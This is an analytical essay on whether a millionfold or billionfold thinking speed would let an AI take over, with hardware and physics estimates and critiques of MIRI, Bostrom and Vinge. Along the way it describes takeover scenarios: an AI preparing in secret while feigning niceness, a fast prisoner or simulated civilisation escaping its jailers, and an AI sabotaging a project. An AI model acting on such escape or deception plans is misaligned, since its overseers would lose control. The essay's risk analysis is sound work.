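# Would thinking a million times faster be enough for an AI to take over?

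## What does it mean for a mind to run a million or a billion times faster?

One argument for expecting an advanced AI system to overpower humanity is based on speed. Electronic components switch far faster than nerve cells. The argument's defenders infer that a machine could one day think as people do but enormously faster, and that people would then be too slow to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape the debate, calls such a machine a speed superintelligence. Nobody has built one, and writers on the subject usually describe its speed with a round number, most often a million times human speed and sometimes a billion.

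### Subjective and external time

A mind's speedup factor is the number of seconds of thinking it does in one second of external time, which is ordinary clock time in the world outside the mind. Subjective time measures how much thinking the mind has done, so it equals external time multiplied by the speedup factor. "Subjective" does not imply that the mind is conscious. A program with no inner life experiences no time, but a subjective year has passed for it once it has done as much thinking as a person does in a year.

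A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster would experience a year in about 32 seconds and do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. A mind running a billion times faster would experience a year in about 32 milliseconds, which is shorter than a blink. In a day it would do 2.7 million years of thinking, roughly nine times as long as our species has existed.

| External time | Subjective time at 10,000× | At 1,000,000× | At 1,000,000,000× |
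|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 second | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 32 years |
| 1 minute | 6.9 days | 1.9 years | 1,900 years |
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 114 years | 114,000 years |
| 1 day | 27 years | 2,700 years | 2.7 million years |

Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom tries to convey how this would feel. At ten thousand times human speed, a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures hold up. Eight hours at a million-fold speedup, for example, come to about 913 years of nonstop thinking. Bostrom then imagines a friend dropping a teacup while the reader's mind runs at ten thousand times normal speed. To the reader, the cup takes several hours to reach the carpet,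 which is enough time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

The figure of hours is a little too high. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is an hour and a quarter at that speedup, and it would have to fall nearly six metres to give the fast mind three hours. Ordering a replacement is more of a problem, because if the online shop takes half a second to answer a request, the answer arrives after the cup has landed. If the courier then takes two days, the new cup comes after 55 subjective years. The delay between sending a request or signal and getting the answer is usually called latency, and the speedup multiplies it just as it multiplies time for reflection.

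To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, light would appear to travel 300 metres per subjective second, about the speed of a jet airliner, according to the online essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*. At a billion-fold speedup, light would cover 30 centimetres in a subjective second, slower than a person strolling. The essay also compares watching a human walk to work with watching grass grow, then revises the comparison because five minutes of the walk would last about a decade at a million-fold speedup.

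### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes speed from two other ways an intellect might be superhuman. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, as in a company or a scientific field, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take. Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive capacity with people who lack it.

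*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on the book, compares improving a mind to improving a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. It explains that extra speed usually helps more than extra minds, because a group has to split its task into parts that members can work on at the same time, it loses effort to communication, and no member finishes a single piece of work any sooner. A chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last therefore suits a fast mind much better than a large group. One apparent advantage of groups is their diversity of knowledge and approaches, though the summary suggests that a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

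Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do through something it builds. In his terms, the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach" but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A speed superintelligence might, for example, spend its subjective centuries designing a mind of higher quality. Defenders of the argument from speed can reasonably cite this point, but the amount of external time this would take matters in a conflict. Designs may need experiments, new hardware or long computer runs before they produce results, and opponents can act in the meantime.

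### Where the idea came from

The million-fold figure dates back at least to 1965, before the microprocessor, when the British statistician I. J. Good predicted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that computers would reach a pulse speed advantage of "say a million over the brain". He did not conclude that they would think a million times faster, because the brain does vastly more things at once than any computer then existing. He thought it fairly probable that a machine would have to copy this parallel design to match human intellect, but not certain, since some of the brain's activity may be redundancy that makes up for unreliable neurons, and a machine with reliable parts could do without it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its ability rather than its speed, as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".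 Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected it to design even better machines, in an "intelligence explosion".

A separate argument did rest on speed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his writing on AI risk. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research, and human-level AIs take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, speed would grow without limit within four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules out an infinite series of doublings, but he thinks the process could still push speed far beyond the human level.

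A millionfold speedup takes about twenty doublings, and the twentieth would come two minutes before the four years are over. The thirtieth, which gives a billion, would come about a tenth of a second before the end. In the last minutes, someone would have to design, manufacture and install whole generations of chips in seconds, so the argument assumes that factories speed up along with the designers. Yudkowsky's web page now marks the essay obsolete, and Chalmers reports that in later work Yudkowsky endorses neither its date for the singularity nor its reasoning from hardware trends. Yudkowsky's *New report*, which announces a longer paper on Good's thesis, instead treats "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue and faster computers as one of several possible investments.

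Chalmers argues that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, and that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge came closest to claiming that thinking a million times faster would be enough for a takeover. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued against the idea that people could safely lock up a superhuman machine and use its answers. He asked readers to imagine themselves confined to a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years in the prisoner's time, he wrote, there is "little doubt" that the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally bring about an escape. He based this prediction on speed alone, but escape is much less than control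 of the world. The masters would also have to read the advice and carry it out before the prisoner could escape, and ten of the prisoner's years last only a little over five minutes for them. Vinge thought such a mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", so it could wait for them, but three weeks would be more than 57,000 subjective years.

Vinge thought a mind could be more formidable than the fast prisoner. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something beyond a sped-up human-equivalent mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

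Whole brain emulation is the clearest example of a mind that is faster but otherwise unchanged, and it is the simplest example Bostrom uses. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. If the simulation runs at the brain's own pace on one machine, a machine ten times faster would run the same mind ten times faster. The speedup is harder to define for an AI with some other design, because the system may be a million times faster than a person at one task and no faster at another. Muehlhauser (2012) sets out a case for an intelligence explosion but explicitly does not assume that faster computers necessarily mean faster "thought".

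### Three assumptions that often travel together

Much of the disagreement about fast minds comes from people picturing different machines. In the speed-only case, the mind thinks as well as an able human but much faster, and it works with today's computers, networks and people at their ordinary speed. In the equipped case, the same mind also has tooling that runs at or near its own speed. Tooling means everything a mind works with besides its own thinking, such as programs, computers, instruments and machines. Copies of the mind also belong to the equipped case, because a thousand copies need a thousand times the hardware and together amount to a collective superintelligence. A mind that also thinks better has a further advantage, which Bostrom calls quality. Neither speed nor equipment includes it by definition.

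*Superintelligence 5* supposes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The comparison with ten people is sound, but the tenfold gain also requires web pages to load ten times faster. If half of a one-minute search is spent waiting for pages, a mind running ten times faster still needs 33 seconds, and an infinitely fast one needs 30. The wait is the bottleneck, the part of a task that does not speed up with thinking and so limits how fast the whole task can be done.

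How much a fast mind gains therefore depends on how much of the world's work consists of this kind of waiting. Bostrom (2009), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If he is right, faster thought would speed up progress a great deal, at least until something else became the limit. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the next instalment of the reading group, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that slower processes would quickly become the bottleneck. Sandberg (2018) similarly distinguishes computing power, which appears to be far from any fundamental limit, from interaction with the physical world, which may be hard to accelerate, partly because large mechanical parts respond slowly. Bostrom recognised this difficulty and suggested that a fast mind might partly cope by being very tiny or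 by living in a virtual world. Those remedies change the mind's surroundings, so they belong to the equipped case, and a virtual world would not make the courier any faster.

### Takeover and near-certainty

A takeover here means an AI system gaining control over the human future against people's will, in a way they cannot reverse. A brief escape from a laboratory would not qualify, nor would a destructive attack from which human institutions recovered. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's outline of a takeover, which has four phases: researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, it prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally it acts in the open. Because the improvement comes before the secret preparation, this AI is already more than a human-level mind running faster when it acts, so the outline is not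 evidence that speed alone would be enough.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival, which makes a takeover possible. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that what counts as one depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it may require safety from every existing or future attack. An AI could cause a catastrophe that destroyed both civilisation and itself without ever holding such an advantage.

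If a mind with a speedup of a million or a billion exists and sets out to take over, is its speed enough to make success near-certain? "Near-certain" here means a probability of roughly 95 per cent or more, a conventional threshold that makes the claim possible to refute. The mind would then fail in at most one of every twenty attempts, including attempts where people notice early, where it has few computers or where its opponents have capable AI of their own. A 40 per cent chance of takeover would be an appalling risk and reason enough never to build the machine, but it would be well below this threshold.

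## Why do some people think speed would be enough to win?

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a widely discussed version of the argument in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk for general readers. The essay is about artificial superintelligence, which MIRI defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. MIRI suggests that readers picture such a system as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed.

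Modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. AI systems already produce text and code far faster than any person, and MIRI sees no reason why this lead should disappear once AI can match the best human minds at every kind of thinking. On this view, the nation of scientists would make about two hundred years of scientific progress every week, and the resulting technology would let the AI beat humanity, just as a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one.

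Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain the figure of 10,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. To leave a wide margin, they suppose that it takes a thousand switching operations in a row to do the work of a single nerve impulse, which still leaves a factor of 10,000. They offer this to illustrate what physics permits, not to predict how anyone will build a mind.

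MIRI calls its nation of scientists a minimum because computers could run faster than that, and because digital minds should also be able to have "qualitatively better thoughts" and share information better. The second reason is about quality, in Bostrom's sense, so MIRI is not claiming that speed alone would be enough. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, but that estimate is for a superintelligence with all of its advantages. MIRI gives no figure for a mind that is merely fast.

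### From years of thinking to years of progress

Ten thousand weeks is 192 years, so "two hundred" is fair rounding. That figure understates the work done, because scientists who never sleep work 168 hours a week, and people working forty hours a week would need about 800 years to match them. At 192 years a week, the thousand years between the two armies would pass in just over five weeks.

However, the 192 years are subjective thinking time, and MIRI converts them into years of scientific progress without stating the assumption that connects the two. Over two real centuries of science, astronomers watched the sky, doctors followed their patients and instrument makers built better microscopes, so theorists kept getting new evidence. Scientists who fit 192 years of thinking into a week would get only a week's worth of new observations. They could make two centuries of progress only if they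 needed very little new evidence or could produce it 10,000 times faster.

MIRI partly concedes the point. It says a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car that is a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. It still expects such a civilisation to move extraordinarily quickly, because good thinkers find ways to get by with fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do. But "extraordinarily quickly" is much vaguer than two hundred years a week, and the army comparison depends on how fast the civilisation would actually move.

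Suppose, for illustration, that the outside world sets the pace for 1 per cent of the time it takes to make a year's progress, and thinking sets the pace for the other 99 per cent. If thinking became 10,000 times faster, progress would be 99 times faster, and a week would bring a little under two years of it. Speeding up thinking further would add very little, because the outside world would then be the bottleneck. A million-fold speedup would make progress 99.99 times faster, and a billion-fold speedup almost exactly 100 times faster. If progress required only thinking, a billion-fold speedup would reduce the thousand years from the 11th century to the 21st to 32 seconds, but physical work such as forging a sword takes longer than that.

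MIRI's argument could still hold at a much lower rate than the one MIRI states. At 99 times the normal pace, a century of progress takes about a year, and few people would expect an army from 1925 to beat one from 2025. But a year also gives humans time to notice what is happening, copy some of the inventions and cut off the electricity.

### Opponents in slow motion

Speed is central to AI safety researcher Andrew Critch's argument, which doesn't involve a technology race. When he explains AI risk to people, he sometimes shows them a video of a crowd that he describes as slowed down about a hundredfold, in which the people hardly move. He says digital minds might one day run ten million times faster than ours, and that we would look like plants or rocks to them. He then asks his listeners to imagine such minds making decisions all over the world for one year, which would be ten million years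 for them, and asks whether things would turn out well for the slow objects in their way.

Critch reports trying the argument on about thirty people and showing the video to half of them. All of them became more thoughtful when he compared humans to plants, and those who saw the video spent more time working out for themselves how things could go wrong. This is some evidence that the video persuades people, but not that its conclusion is right. One reader calculated from the camera's frame rate that the slowdown was closer to 26-fold than a hundredfold. The error hardly matters, because at ten million times human speed, one second would last 116 days for the AI.

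The video does convey a real advantage. Another reader compared it to a conflict between two armies or two companies in which one side gets only four days a year, which is roughly the position of people facing an opponent that thinks a hundred times faster. Against MIRI's nation of scientists, the slow side would get 53 minutes a year, and against a mind that thinks a million times faster, it would get 32 seconds. The fast side could reconsider its plan after every move, check each sentence before saying it, and often correct its mistakes before anyone noticed them.

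Speed can also partly make up for not having many copies when a mind deals with people. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could hold 10,000 telephone conversations at once, switching between them and giving each as much thought as a human caller would. It would need enough telephone lines and the ability to keep track of the conversations, but no copies of itself. This would be extremely useful for recruiting helpers or raising money, although the people it called would still take minutes to answer and days to act.

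Critch asks his listeners to imagine decisions *and actions* that are ten million times faster, but the video is misleading about actions because trucks, cranes and robot arms would look as frozen as the people do, including any that belong to the AI. Readers raised this objection, and one added that the energy of a moving part grows with the square of its speed, so a drone that moved a hundred times faster would need about 10,000 times the energy. Critch himself says that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that it is "a big deal in a lot of scenarios", which is a reasonable position but a much weaker one than near-certainty.

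### A civilisation in a box

The picture of AI as a fast civilisation is older than MIRI's essay. In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, humanity is the fast mind. The average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day some of the stars begin to brighten and others to dim, and the changes carry a message. It arrives at roughly one bit a second and stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. Physicists and cryptographers spend years on it and begin to suspect that it comes from outside their universe.

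Rational Animations brought the story to a wider audience with an animated film, *That Alien Message* (2024), adapted by Arthur Frost. In the film, humans live in a simulation built by aliens. The humans spend millions of subjective years studying the aliens' communications and technology, exploit weaknesses in the aliens' systems to make self-replicating machines, and escape.

The plot resembles Vinge's prisoner with the slow-thinking jailers, except that the prisoner is now a whole civilisation. That changes the argument a good deal, because the people in the story have universities, telescopes, computers and one another, all running at the same speed as their thoughts. Only their contact with the aliens is slow. They are also cleverer than real people, so this is the equipped case with large numbers and some extra quality added.

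According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later forum post that reintroduced the story, its main lesson is how much a thinker can learn from very little evidence, not how much speed helps. A large enough team of experts, going over a transmission bit by bit, could supposedly work out something like Galileo's account of gravity from one or two frames of a picture. If that is right, it helps with the problem in MIRI's arithmetic, because a mind that learns so much from each observation could make do with a week's worth. But drawing better conclusions from the same data requires better thinking, not just faster thinking. The story also isn't evidence of how often a real prisoner would find the weaknesses it needs, since its author chose to put them there.

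MIRI has used images of this kind for more than fifteen years, according to a contributor to *The Problem*. The same contributor noted that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar image, a "country of geniuses", to tell a different story about what AI could do for people. A fast nation of scientists could therefore lead to very different outcomes, and a prediction of takeover needs further claims about what the nation wants and who can stop it.

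### One or two dimensions

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to a claim about speed alone. They write that even if AI is strongly superior to humans on only one or two dimensions, "this may suffice for a decisive advantage." Speed could be one of those dimensions. As evidence, they cite groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. Both sides in that conflict had the same kind of brain, whereas an AI could differ from us far more.

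The conquest of Mexico supports part of this. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Besides steel and horses, he had tens of thousands of local allies with grievances against the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. An AI could try to recruit allies too, and the telephone calls described above show why a fast mind might be good at it. But the Spaniards' advantages did not include faster thinking, and they brought their weapons with them.

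Cortés won, and a theory that draws only on winners will overestimate how often an advantage is enough. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520 with heavy losses, and he might not have recovered. Eight years later Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same equipment, and only four of them eventually reached Mexico. This record fits the "may" in the book's claim, but it wouldn't support a claim of 95 per cent.

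### Ideas and weapons

MIRI's army comparison has a similar problem. A 21st-century army would meet an 11th-century one with aircraft, artillery, fuel, radios and trained soldiers, because an industrial economy had already produced them. A fast mind would start with only ideas, and however advanced its physics, its opponents would own all the world's weapons on the first day.

A closer comparison would be a group of modern engineers who arrive in the 11th century with their knowledge but no equipment. They know how a rifle works, but to make many rifles they need consistent steel, machine tools and reliable propellant, which require miners, smiths and a ruler who will pay for it all. They might do very well eventually. They might also fail to persuade the ruler, or be attacked by a local lord with thirty horsemen in their first week.

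This version is unfair to the AI in one respect, because the engineers find a medieval economy and the AI finds a modern one. In another part of the supplement, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI wouldn't need to invent industrial machines because it could take control of ours. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed us. It also wouldn't have to raise a population over centuries, because anyone with the hardware can copy a trained AI in minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025.

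With these resources, an AI would need much less time to turn an idea into a weapon, but it would be relying on more than fast thinking. Our robots and laboratories run at their own pace whoever controls them, and copies add numbers rather than speed. Taking control of the machines is also a large part of what the AI has to achieve, so an argument that it will win cannot assume it already has them.

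The comparison works best for weapons that need almost no manufacturing. A method of breaking into a computer system is ready to use almost as soon as someone has devised and checked it, and so is a persuasive lie. MIRI also expects a fast mind to favour very small machines and engineered microorganisms, because small things can work and multiply much faster than large ones. An AI that chose such weapons could avoid many of the engineers' problems, although it would still have to find a laboratory and get the designs to work.

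### Critics and replies

When MIRI reposted its essay *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called its claim of two hundred years a week "nonsense". The commenter argued that scientific progress is "lumpy and path dependent". A discovery such as quantum mechanics can lead to many others, and then the field may stall because the problems are hard, the instruments don't exist or everyone has taken a wrong turn. Geniuses also get stuck, and they make mistakes that other people have to catch. The commenter concluded that an AI would have to avoid errors and wrong turns altogether to keep up MIRI's pace.

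That last step goes too far. Any two centuries of real science include plenty of errors and dead ends, so a figure based on the historical rate already accounts for them. A fast mind could also get through many wrong turns quickly if they took only thought. Uneven progress can even help the AI, which might make a discovery as important as quantum mechanics in its first week. But it does weaken any claim of near-certainty, because nobody can know in advance whether the discovery that wins a war will come soon or take centuries of thought. The commenter's point about equipment is stronger. Some questions need something like the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva, and simulations eventually diverge from reality. MIRI concedes much of this in its remark about grocery shopping.

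Other commenters questioned how suddenly the superior mind would arrive. MIRI had written that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outperforms every human at it immediately or very soon afterwards. Critics pointed to counterexamples. A sympathetic commenter called the wording hyperbolic and said that chess programs took about forty years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and Go programs about eight. The commenter suggested saying instead that humans usually cannot compete "within just a handful of years".

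In the army comparison, the 11th-century army has no warning and no modern weapons. But if AI at about the human level existed for several years first, people would know what was coming and could use those systems for research and defence. One critic thought that a three-year window would make a takeover three times less likely. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a city raising a dragon. Whatever the citizens learn from the harmless baby has to work on the adult the first time it is strong enough to burn down the city, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. In this reply, he was discussing whether people can control a dangerous AI, and he assumed that an adult dragon would win. He gave no separate reason to think that speed would make the dragon strong enough.

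Peter McCluskey replied at more length in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025). He accepts that AI can go beyond the human level and that careless choices of goals might well lead to AIs conquering humans, and he does not dispute what MIRI says about speed or armies. He disagrees most about alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that people can live with. MIRI thinks researchers are nowhere near solving it, while he is about 70 per cent confident that they already have the basic ideas. He also rejects MIRI's hint that superintelligence is nearly inevitable once AI reaches the human level. He suggests that an AI about as capable as Elon Musk might see that a smarter AI would endanger its own goals, and might warn the developers or sabotage the project. He is about 85 per cent confident that before any AI can conquer the world, another will be able to convince most voters that AI is a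 bigger concern than nuclear weapons. He concludes that the sound parts of MIRI's argument justify about half of its concern. If he is right, a superintelligence is less likely to turn against people than MIRI believes, and less likely to find them unprepared, but this doesn't settle how much a hostile AI would gain from speed.

### Which premises are about speed?

The argument for victory draws on all of the premises below. A mind in the speed-only case is entitled to the first three.

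| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A machine mind can run at least 10,000 times faster than a human one | Speed |
| It does about 192 years of thinking in a week | Speed |
| It can make plans and deal with thousands of people between its opponents' moves | Speed |
| Its 192 years of thinking produce about 192 years of science | Experiments and instruments that keep pace, or a need for very few of them |
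| It turns new science into weapons quickly | Laboratories, factories, robots and cooperative people |
| It amounts to a nation of scientists | Numbers, and enough hardware for the copies |
| It thinks better than brilliant humans do | Quality |
| People do not stop it before it is ready | Secrecy, and opponents who are slow or poorly equipped |
| A large technological lead makes victory near-certain | How reliably such leads win, which the conquistadors' mixed record leaves open |

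## How large a speedup could hardware deliver?

Figures such as a million and a billion come from comparing electronic parts with nerve cells. Yudkowsky and Soares start from a ratio of ten million, which compares a processor that ticks a billion times a second with a neuron that fires a hundred times a second. Choosing a neuron that fires once a second would raise the ratio to a billion, and choosing one that fires a few hundred times would lower it to a few million. Wires also carry signals over a million times faster than the fastest nerve fibres do, at more than half the speed of light compared with about 100 metres a second.

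These ratios compare parts, but a thought takes many operations, some of which cannot start until earlier ones finish. A machine's speedup depends on how long the whole chain takes, including the time its fast parts spend waiting.

### From clock ticks to thoughts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes about a hundred layers of calculation, and each layer needs the result of the one before. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil worked out how long this takes on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI models. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, because the chip has to start the job and fetch the data. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about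 100 microseconds. Two hundred of these in a row take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second, or one every 28 million ticks.

Chips that run language models wait mostly for memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that memory limits these systems more than arithmetic does. For every new token, the chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, and it uses each only once before the next token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a small model whose 7 billion parameters fill 14 gigabytes. An A100 chip reads about 2,039 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least about 7 milliseconds. That limits one user to about 145 tokens a second, although the chip could do the arithmetic for roughly 10,000.

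Engineers can speed up a model by splitting it across many chips. Steinhardt (2022) estimated in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* that a large cluster of A100s could produce a token in about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with the 250 milliseconds a person takes to read a word. He also found that running each chip at half its capacity would cut the time to a quarter, and running it at a tenth would cut the time to a hundredth. If this continued indefinitely, anyone with enough money could achieve a million-fold speedup.

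The speedup from adding chips stops because the chips have to exchange results. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reports that pooling a single byte across the chips of a standard Nvidia machine takes about 30 microseconds. Steinhardt's model needs 160 multiplications in sequence. If each ended with such an exchange, the delays alone would add up to 4.8 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to about 200 tokens a second. Epoch AI also finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters would run about ten times more slowly. This matters if better thinking needs a larger model.

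### The ten-thousandfold estimate

The 10,000-fold figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's book already allows a thousand operations in a row for each nerve impulse. Some readers still called the passage an egregious error, arguing that an impulse might represent far more than a thousand, perhaps billions, because a neuron combines signals from about a thousand connections.

Defenders of the book replied that operations done in parallel take no extra time. They read the thousand operations as a thousand clock ticks. A multiplication takes about eight ticks, so a thousand ticks is enough for more than a hundred multiplications in sequence and any number in parallel. One critic withdrew the objection after this explanation.

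The reply holds for a machine with enough circuits to do all the parallel work at once. But the book says that its figure applies even to modern hardware, where the case is much weaker. One critic considered 7,000 fully connected neurons, less than a ten-millionth of the number in a human brain. The critic calculated that an H100, the successor to the A100, would need about a millisecond to imitate what they do in a hundredth of a second, which is only ten times faster than the brain. The calculation overstates the work, because it multiplies two large matrices, while one round of firing only requires multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers. The chip would still have to read 49 million connection strengths. At two bytes each and 3.35 terabytes a second, that takes about 29 microseconds, for a speedup of roughly 340.

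### A circuit for every connection

The brain avoids this delay because each connection between neurons stores its own strength and does its share of the calculation. A machine could do the same if every connection had its own circuit, and the estimates of a millionfold or greater speedup depend on this design.

One forum estimate puts the speedup for whole brain emulations at between a million and a hundred million times. It divides 5 billion switches a second by 200 neuron firings a second to get 25 million. This treats one switch as equal to one firing. With the book's allowance of a thousand ticks per firing, the result is 25,000. The estimate also assumes that an emulation can leave out the fine detail inside cells. Its author expected that a general-purpose supercomputer would struggle to run an emulation even at human speed.

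An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil with a more detailed case. The engineer imagined a model with 175 billion connections, about the size of GPT-3, and a machine that gives each connection its own multiplying circuit. An H100 has about 564,000 such circuits, so the machine would need as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. The engineer estimated that the brain takes one or two thousand steps a second, and concluded that the machine could run one to two million times faster.

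He then checked the figure against human reaction time. A person takes about 300 milliseconds to respond to an event, which might involve 187 layers of neurons in sequence. To respond a million times faster, in 300 nanoseconds, the machine must process each layer in about 1.6 nanoseconds. If a layer takes ten ticks, the clock must run at 6.25 billion ticks a second. Ordinary chips reach physical limits at around 5 billion, and an H100 runs at 1.755 billion, which would give a speedup of about 280,000. The engineer's figure of a million is therefore somewhat, but not wildly, optimistic.

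The cost depends on how many connections a mind needs. Patel and Singh put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, so 310,000 of them would cost $8–9 billion, which a large technology company could afford. Erdil suggested 10¹⁵ circuits for something closer to a brain, which would cost at least $44 trillion at the same prices. Purpose-built chips could be far cheaper. Nobody yet knows which size is closer to what human-level thinking requires.

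Erdil's main objection was that signals would have too far to travel. Laid out flat, 10¹⁵ circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs more than three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole sheet could act in step only about 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the brain's pace. The engineer answered that designers would divide the network among thousands of optically linked chips, with a cluster for each layer. Every chip could then keep its own fast clock, but Erdil pointed out that a signal would still have to travel from the first layer to the last before the next step of thought could begin. Stacking the silicon would help more. If each sheet took up a millimetre, two square kilometres would fit into a cube about 13 metres wide, provided engineers could cool it.

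### Physical limits

Future machines need not use today's transistors. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, notes that electronic and optical devices can already switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Molecular machines could reach about 10¹⁵ changes of state a second. Above that rate, each change involves more energy than the chemical bonds do, and the machine starts to break up. Sandberg concludes that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than this limit. If the book's estimate of a 10,000-fold speedup were right for present hardware, switching 100,000 times faster would make the speedup a billion-fold.

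More exotic physics allows much larger speedups. Sandberg cites a calculation that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. But its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so we can't use the figure to predict what an engineer might build.

Signal speed has much less room for improvement than switching speed, because optical fibre already carries signals at 70 per cent of the speed of light. A fast mind must therefore be small. Signals take very roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds to cross a human brain, depending on the nerve fibres they use. In a machine that thinks the same way, signals must cross in 10 to 100 *subjective* milliseconds, which sets the machine's maximum width. The last column below multiplies the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, by the speedup.

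| Speedup | External time for a signal to cross | Maximum width at the speed of light | Power at the brain's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000× | 1–10 microseconds | 300 metres–3 kilometres | 200 kilowatts |
| 1,000,000× | 10–100 nanoseconds | 3–30 metres | 20 megawatts |
| 1,000,000,000× | 10–100 picoseconds | 3 millimetres–3 centimetres | 20 gigawatts |

At a million-fold speedup, the mind must fit into a space somewhere between the size of a room and that of a large building. If its signals travel through optical fibre, its maximum size shrinks to between 2 and 21 metres. The power required is also manageable. Erdil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as an H100 chip, which draws 700 watts. A million H100s would use 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station, while chips as efficient as the brain would use 20 megawatts.

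A billion-fold speedup is much harder. At the brain's efficiency, the machine would use as much power as twenty large nuclear reactors produce and turn it all into heat inside a cube at most three centimetres wide. That is about 740 million watts per cubic centimetre. A modern processor gives off about 1,000, counting only the thin layer of the chip itself.

The design could work if computing became far more efficient, but people disagree about how much more efficient it can get. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics permits. An improvement of that size would reduce 20 gigawatts to 40 kilowatts, or about 1,500 watts per cubic centimetre in the largest cube that the signals allow. Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), replies that the brain is already close to the limit for conventional computing, because a connection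 between neurons does far more than a simple switch and needs far more energy. If he is right, a billion-fold speedup for a mind of human complexity would require a radically different kind of computer. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the machine would need nearly all the improvement he thinks possible.

One of Cannell's critics answered that efficiency hardly matters, because a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Such a brain would have more computing power, but its size would limit its speed. Light takes a microsecond to cross a factory 300 metres long, so by the standard in the table, a mind that used the whole building for each thought could run at most 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a person. A small part of the brain could run faster, but it would have only its share of the knowledge and computing power.

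### How fast do language models run now?

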